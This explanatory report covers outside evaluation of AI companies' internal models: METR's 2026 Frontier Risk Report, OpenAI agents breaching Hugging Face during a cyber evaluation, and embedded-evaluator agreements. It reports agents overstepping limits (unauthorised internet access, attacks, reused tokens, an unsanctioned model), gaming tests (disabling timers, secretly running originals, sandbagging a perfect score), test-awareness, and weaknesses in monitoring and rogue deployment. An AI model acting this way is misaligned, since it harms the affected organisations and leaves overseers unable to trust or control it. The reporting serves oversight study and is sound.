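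Several outside tests provoked similar behavior in finished or nearly finished models. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published before the breach, described frequent cheating in tests. It also described attempts to involve another copy of the model in a cover-up, based on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to METR.

UK AISI's cyber evaluation of 122 runs began on 25 July, 12 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, which was too late to serve as a warning. It is still good evidence of what an ordinary outside test can find. The 19 out-of-scope events occurred even though the instructions put several systems off limits, and OpenAI reports that, in the institute's view, GPT-5.6 Sol could have completed the task without its two unsanctioned actions. In one of them, the model reused a token left by another developer's agent, a small, accidental version of the sharing that took place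 in OpenAI's evaluation.

UK AISI also caught GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra attempting supply-chain attacks in its September tests. But its researchers had designed those scenarios with the summer's incidents in mind, and writing a test for a behaviour is much easier after it has been publicly reported.

These results suggest that the strongest form of the claim is wrong. A test of a finished model could have revealed a willingness to attack real systems for the sake of a score, and METR's June report came fairly close to doing so. The scale would have been much harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's runs, and neither was close in scale to hundreds of agents breaking into a company together.

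### Foreseeing a behaviour and detecting an event

A test before release can show that a model is liable to break out of an exercise, but it can't detect a later attack, such as 700 agents attacking a company on a particular Saturday in July. Catching that requires someone to watch the model at work, understand what they see and have the authority to stop it.

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and their unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to the cyber evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity made the shared server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day, found that the agents had gained administrator access, and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed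 cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack began. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an admission that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about other activity by its agents, and on 20 July it found the connection to the intrusion. OpenAI believes its product protections would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the evaluation ran without them.

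Anthropic also discovered its three cases after the fact. According to SC Media, it reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, and two of the affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. These runs were all tests, so testing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice what it does during the test.

Better forecasts would have helped OpenAI only if they had changed how it ran the evaluation. OpenAI could have read METR's June findings as a warning about its own sandbox, and separated the agents more strictly or kept its product monitoring on. But it already had stronger evidence, because its own agents had reached the internet in May. Outside observers might have taken that evidence more seriously, as Apollo's researchers reportedly believe, but they would have needed to see the alert of 27 June, understand it better than the staff on call did, and persuade OpenAI to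 stop the run.

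## What did METR learn when it tested internal models?

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR tested whether AI agents inside leading companies could start running without anyone's permission. It used the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have kept it going against a serious effort to stop it. This is the clearest public case of outsiders testing models because companies use them internally, whether or not they plan to release them.

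### How the pilot worked

In late 2025, METR (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, repeat the assessment periodically, and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The early 2026 exercise was a pilot for this plan.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens.

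METR's four participants only partly overlapped with the five developers that have announced agreements with the US government's CAISI. Meta took part but had no announced agreement, while Microsoft and xAI have agreements but did not take part.

### Assessing a company instead of a release

A pre-release test helps show whether one model is safe enough to give to customers. METR wanted to know how dangerous a company's own use of AI was at a particular time, which depends partly on the company. The same model could do far more damage at a company that neither limits its permissions nor reads its logs than at one that does both. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from a careers advice organisation, also argues that evaluating only the model leaves out the opportunities that the company's technical set-up gives it.

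Regularly scheduled assessments can also include models with no release date, and a company can't postpone them by delaying a launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing a single model when it is released. METR is judging its own method, but the Hugging Face breach supports its view, since no release test was due for the model that did most of the damage.

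The schedule also leaves gaps. According to 80,000 Hours, METR designed the method to run every six months. If each round lasts a month and covers every model in use during that month, a model that staff start using the day after a round ends will wait five months for the next one. If new models also arrive evenly through the year, they will wait about two months on average, including the one in six that arrive during a round and don't wait at all. A company could also use a model for four months between rounds and retire it without METR assessing it. Testing at release would catch some of these models sooner, so a company would need both kinds of assessment to close most of the gaps.

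### What the agents could do

METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, it used four of its own benchmarks, two external ones, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It combined the results with what the companies told it about their use of agents and with public evidence of what AI had and hadn't achieved.

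The agents were already doing significant engineering work inside the companies. When they could easily check their progress, for example when rewriting existing software or looking for security flaws, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

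The models were much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A METR researcher who had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting it. Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, a model that could judge 60% of them correctly on average would still get half or fewer right about one time in six. The result therefore suggests that the models lack a strong ability to judge these strategies, but they may have a slight one.

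80,000 Hours describes a less technical example of poor judgment. Someone gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of the four runs.

### Whether they would try

METR collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved and rated them for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach meant how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness meant the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. The incidents came from system cards, private disclosures by the companies, and METR's own tests. METR put little weight on benchmarks that try to measure a model's propensity for harm or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment.

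On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete the task or appear to complete it. According to 80,000 Hours, which quotes the report, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. In other cases, one agent had to make a program run faster but disabled the timer instead. Another had to recreate a program from scratch but secretly ran the original in the background. A third got hold of the answer key and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious.

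Opus 4.6 was already on sale when METR's testing window opened, so an outsider could have measured its cheating without Anthropic's help. The new arrangement was useful because it gave METR private incident reports, which only the companies could have provided.

Cheating on a test is much less extreme than starting a secret operation, but 80,000 Hours links the two by arguing that an agent that runs short of computing power before finishing a task has a reason to take more. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular model, but the account had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for someone offering a free model, and used that instead.

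METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. The "motive" in its conclusion is therefore mainly to finish the current task.

### Whether they would succeed

The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and METR found that it could fail against a determined adversary. METR thought current models would find it very hard to exploit these weaknesses, because monitors that read the models' reasoning would probably detect the planning.

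That judgment depends on whether the models have to reason in readable text, and METR had evidence on this that it could not have obtained by testing the models through an interface. METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of dependent reasoning steps without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A model trained to produce legible-looking reasoning might write a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. METR supplemented these statements with experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be and how well the models performed without it.

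The evidence may have aged quickly, given how much more control GPT-6 Astra later showed over its written reasoning.

### A small rogue deployment

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. 80,000 Hours describes the minimal foothold available at Anthropic as enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

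80,000 Hours also drops METR's "plausibly" when it summarises the conclusion, saying that models at all four companies "now have" the means, motive and opportunity. METR estimated what agents could have done, and its conclusion doesn't imply that any had done it.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. The summer's incidents partly tested its conclusions. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, agents were able to do a lot before a company understood what was happening. But OpenAI had launched those agents itself, and it shut down the research model within days of finding the connection. The agents were apparently only trying to get a passing score, so the episode is little evidence of how well they could have resisted a shutdown if they had tried.

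### Did METR get the most capable models?

METR presumably had to rely on each company to say which of its models was the most capable, and even an honest answer could have gone out of date during the exercise. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the window opened, so the company's most capable usable model was probably different by the end.

According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but could not give a precise figure because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. The timing roughly fits METR's Frontier Risk Report, but 80,000 Hours points out that METR doesn't say whether Mythos Preview was one of the models it assessed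 for that report.

"Most capable" is also ambiguous. One model may be best at hacking and another at mathematics, and a partly trained checkpoint may already outperform the version staff use. A company that ranked its models by general ability could, without lying, leave out a specialised one like the research model in the Hugging Face breach.

METR had some ways to catch a false answer. Its researcher at Anthropic might have noticed staff using a stronger model, and a company would look bad if it later released a model it had clearly finished before the window. Neither check works well for a model that a few people use and nobody ever releases. A complete list of internal models, with the dates when training ended, would help more. Anthropic supplied something similar for a later METR assessment. It shared codenames for three recent unreleased models and one from 2022, and METR's report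 gives the months when training ended for the three recent ones, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR would still need training records or staff interviews to confirm that such a list was complete.

If a company held back a stronger model, METR's warning that agents could start a small rogue deployment would probably still apply, since a stronger model could presumably do so too. Its reassuring findings would be less certain because they depend on the models being bad at strategy and stealth, and a stronger model might be better at both. METR's findings about what agents could do therefore deserve more confidence than its findings about what they couldn't do.

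### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve the industry report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required review and approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

Even so, METR warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information in the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company other than the four named participants joined, disliked its private report and left.

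The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only redactions that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR also held back by choice. Because it depends on good relations with the companies, it challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capability. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on its Substack post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems a fair description of the pilot. The lack of comparisons is particularly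 unhelpful for anyone interested in internal use, because METR found that monitoring varied in quality but avoided showing the public which company's was worst.

METR has since negotiated stronger terms with one company, Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risk and could require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

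Better terms won't make the underlying methods more reliable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who led the report, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which gives her personal view, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them.

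### Sixty-four days to publication

METR published the report 64 days after the window closed on 16 March, and 92 days after it opened. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month, as Transformer reported. By mid-May, 80,000 Hours had quoted the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. So at least two of the four companies had released newer models by the time the report came out, and they may have had stronger ones internally.

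Some delay was unavoidable, because METR had to write four private reports and wait for each company to decide what it could disclose. The companies presumably learned the findings earlier and could fix problems before the public heard of them. But METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on the day the model was released, less than a month after receiving the first checkpoint. That evaluation gave the public current information about a product, while the Frontier Risk Report described how companies had been using AI in late winter.

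### Checking a document instead of a model

METR also examines internal use by reviewing the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that the risk of sabotage from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts.

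In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6 and again received the unredacted text. Besides the company's evidence, it used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from evaluations it had not yet released.

A review from May best shows what checking a document can achieve. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model, or a weaker one, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as a negative one. More generally, METR objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed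 up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

METR could not have found the miscounted response by testing Opus 4.6, however long it had access. But the evidence that settled the matter was available largely because Opus 4.6 was a public product. A model that is used only inside the company has no customers who might report what it can do, and it may have no outside evaluations, so a reviewer would have to rely much more on the company's own evidence. Even for Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied substantially on internal research tests, monitoring and the survey. METR (2026) notes in its updated review that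 it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the published report.

Anthropic's reports now cover some models that it doesn't intend to release. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an internal system called Model 2 in its assessment of misalignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had no plans to release Model 2, and it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

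METR reviewed two parts of that report under different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the misalignment review "relatively lightweight". The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. The review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the end of the period the report covered, which was a longer delay than for METR's tests of internal models.

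For the part on automated research, METR had extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Has METR repeated the exercise?

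METR said in May that it "tentatively" planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by 20 November. It released new results that day on how useful models are for AI research, but the tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used public models. The repeat may still be under way. If it took as long as the pilot, a round that began after 20 August would not have been published by 20 November.

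METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a successor, but it covers only one company and instead examines how much AI is speeding up that company's research. Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, though this figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews.

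METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup could help other developers go faster and make the risks worse. In the pilot, METR had said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it noted. Readers therefore got less of the evidence in the autumn than in the spring, even though METR saw more of Anthropic's research. They still had to rely on the report about February and March for an independent view of all four companies, and that report did not compare them.

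## What can evaluators working inside a company see?

When METR tested internal models in early 2026, it relied mostly on the models and information each company chose to share. The exception was Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks on site. By November, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. Embedded evaluators can learn which models staff use and what those models do at work, which they couldn't learn by prompting a model through an interface. How much they can tell the public varies greatly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish the results.

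### What evaluators gain by being inside

Training records can explain behaviour that a tester could otherwise only observe. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward. If a task's scorer is flawed, the model can learn to cheat. An evaluator inside the company could check a random sample of tasks for flawed scorers, and test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see when the cheating began.

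*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.), a paper led by researchers at the policy organisation GovAI, cites an error that Anthropic reported in its own training. In 8% of training episodes, the reward depended partly on the reasoning the model wrote in its scratchpad. That can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well but hides what it is doing. Someone testing the finished model would have had little chance of finding the error.

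Logs of internal use record the tasks that staff gave a model and what it did. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They could ask OpenAI's staff how the data was compiled, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. Even so, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because some runs had ended early or their environments had reset. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

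Monitoring records help an evaluator check whether a company was watching its models. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the breach. An evaluator who could read the rules for assigning traffic to monitors might have noticed the gap.

Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which checks people skip when they are busy. Evaluators can compare what staff say with incident reports, unredacted risk reports and records of how the company decided a model was ready for internal use.

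An evaluator could do some of this remotely, but Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site work, partly because a company can share more when it controls the room and the devices. Copies of internal systems for remote testers also go out of date quickly. In the three-week pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring, including one at Anthropic that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

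### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer to outside testers than it is in actual use.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. They taught the models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests, which would distort the comparison.

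The researchers checked this by altering the models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought*. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about a possible test, and rarer when they added them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Ordinary training can make models more aware of being tested. The rate at which o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during the part of its training that aimed to improve its capabilities, according to a study cited by Charnock and colleagues. These figures count only what the model wrote, so its actual awareness may have been higher.

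Records of real work avoid much of this problem. The model produced them while doing jobs that staff wanted done, usually before any evaluator had asked to see them, so the request could not have affected its behavior. The model might still have treated the work as a test, but an evaluator can at least see how it behaved in real use.

Logs record only how the model behaved in situations that happened to arise. A model that would sabotage a training run if nobody were looking may never have had the chance, so evaluators also need to create situations that tempt it to misbehave. Knowledge of real incidents helps them do this well. For example, Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, but the model showed a strong tendency to join in when researchers simulated the Hugging Face attack.

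### Three short visits

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March covered only part of the system that monitors the company's agents. It was a one-off exercise, with a follow-up only tentatively planned.

That summer METR and Redwood Research did two separate pieces of work at OpenAI, with overlapping dates. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one of them, a test of the company's monitoring. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, and they had not verified its statement that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

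The other piece of work was the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The investigators planned two days on site but needed six, because early drafts of their report raised questions they had to go back and resolve. They could not query the research model and had no direct access to data from the company's infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

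OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the investigators' report, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays reporting by Reuters. The investigators said their main conclusions stayed the same. Readers can't check that without the earlier draft, and a change of emphasis can affect how they understand the report even if every conclusion is unchanged.

### From the September pledges to signed terms

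In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to go well beyond these short visits by giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. The team could publish its key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact information that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to third parties or a security risk, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access", and his company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

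As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October, at least towards some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

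Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It promised not to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or safety practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

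Only METR has these terms, which Reuters describes as the top of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company.

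OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, divide the work among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not encourage it
- strong tests do not provoke it
- models have not attempted it during internal use
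- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The claim about internal use is the most directly relevant here, because Apollo can't assess it without records of what models did at work.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of monitoring, but its scope was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) was published.

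Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes), will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

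| Arrangement | Evaluators and duration | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | METR published an account | Sensitive information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, monitoring pilot | One person each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose this |
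| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, incident investigation | Small team, six days on site in July and August | Transcripts and message-board entries; no queries to the research model | Detailed report | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Systems and tools comparable to those of internal risk teams; no customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No prior approval | Narrow categories; METR may challenge redactions publicly |
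| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports with independent conclusions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and monitoring records from one training run | Findings, after redaction | Confidential information |
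| Transluce at OpenAI | Number not stated; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts, safety documents | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Model internals during training | Lessons and findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

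METR's terms at Anthropic come close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's terms do not match Altman's pledge. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, and notes that the company acted voluntarily. But he adds that OpenAI linked the agreements to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and he suspects a retreat. OpenAI may still extend the access. It has called this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader and deeper access for a follow-up in early 2027.

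The new arrangements have produced few findings so far. Transluce had not started when OpenAI announced the agreements, and Apollo had not given a start date. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report by the six-person team at Anthropic. METR also did a separate 11-week assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. That assessment must have begun before Anthropic announced the embedded team, and it isn't clear how much the team contributed to it.

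### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers appear to have done less. Charnock and colleagues report embedded assessments only at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they say Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for them. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which required less openness than hosting evaluators. Meta has a recent reason to host them, since news emerged in August 2026 that a faulty test environment had let one of its models reach the internet and compromise another company's systems.

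An assessment can remain unknown to the public for months. Charnock and colleagues call the investigation of the Hugging Face breach the second embedded assessment, apparently because METR and Redwood had not yet published anything about their monitoring pilot at OpenAI. One of the other companies could also have hosted evaluators without disclosing it publicly.

### What critics object to

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the scope of OpenAI's agreements is very narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help evaluators by telling them what they are missing.

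Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects these employees, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule is particularly damaging for an assessment of internal use, because an engineer who is not on the list, has seen a model misbehave and thinks managers are playing it down could not explain the problem to Apollo until the company had been told.

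Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, but if it did, readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach and one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. He thinks embedded auditing fails if a company hires auditors for a specific job instead of giving them real employee-level access.

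Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He also argues that six people with employee-level access would face an employee-level volume of documents and spend most of their time keeping up. But John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for.

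Six people must leave much of the company unexamined, as Krell says, but they could still be useful. America's nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, according to Charnock and colleagues, and one METR researcher found real weaknesses in three weeks. METR's larger disadvantage is that an AI company changes its models and tools much faster than a power plant changes its reactor, and that there are far fewer settled rules about what to check.

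Commercial ties are a separate reason to doubt evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent of the developer, which rules out owning its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Any business between Accenture and Anthropic would give Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, even if Anthropic paid nothing for the assessment.

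Goodfire is in a similar position. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its work looks much like contract work. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In every case, the developer chooses who examines it. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

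### Security, trade secrets and missing standards

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator on the premises might overhear plans unrelated to the assessment, or learn engineers' methods, which are hard to forget and valuable to a competitor. Someone who steals an evaluator's login details might reach the model's weights or disable its safeguards. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

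Many of these dangers are reasons to bring evaluators inside the company instead of sending material out. The company can then supply the laptops, log what evaluators open and check what leaves the building. Some companies want stricter controls, and according to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR could comply with such a ban by sending different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, but a smaller organisation might have to choose between them. Constant observation would probably do more harm than the ban, because employees may not speak frankly in front of a colleague who reports to management.

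Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the US must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

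Trade secrets are harder to handle in publications because details of how a model was trained may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging its risk. A company could reasonably withhold a training method, but it has a weaker case for withholding a statement that an internal model tried to evade monitoring, because that would give competitors little help.

Companies also worry that evaluators' notes could be used as evidence in lawsuits. An American court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to host evaluators. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers who do host them will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone.

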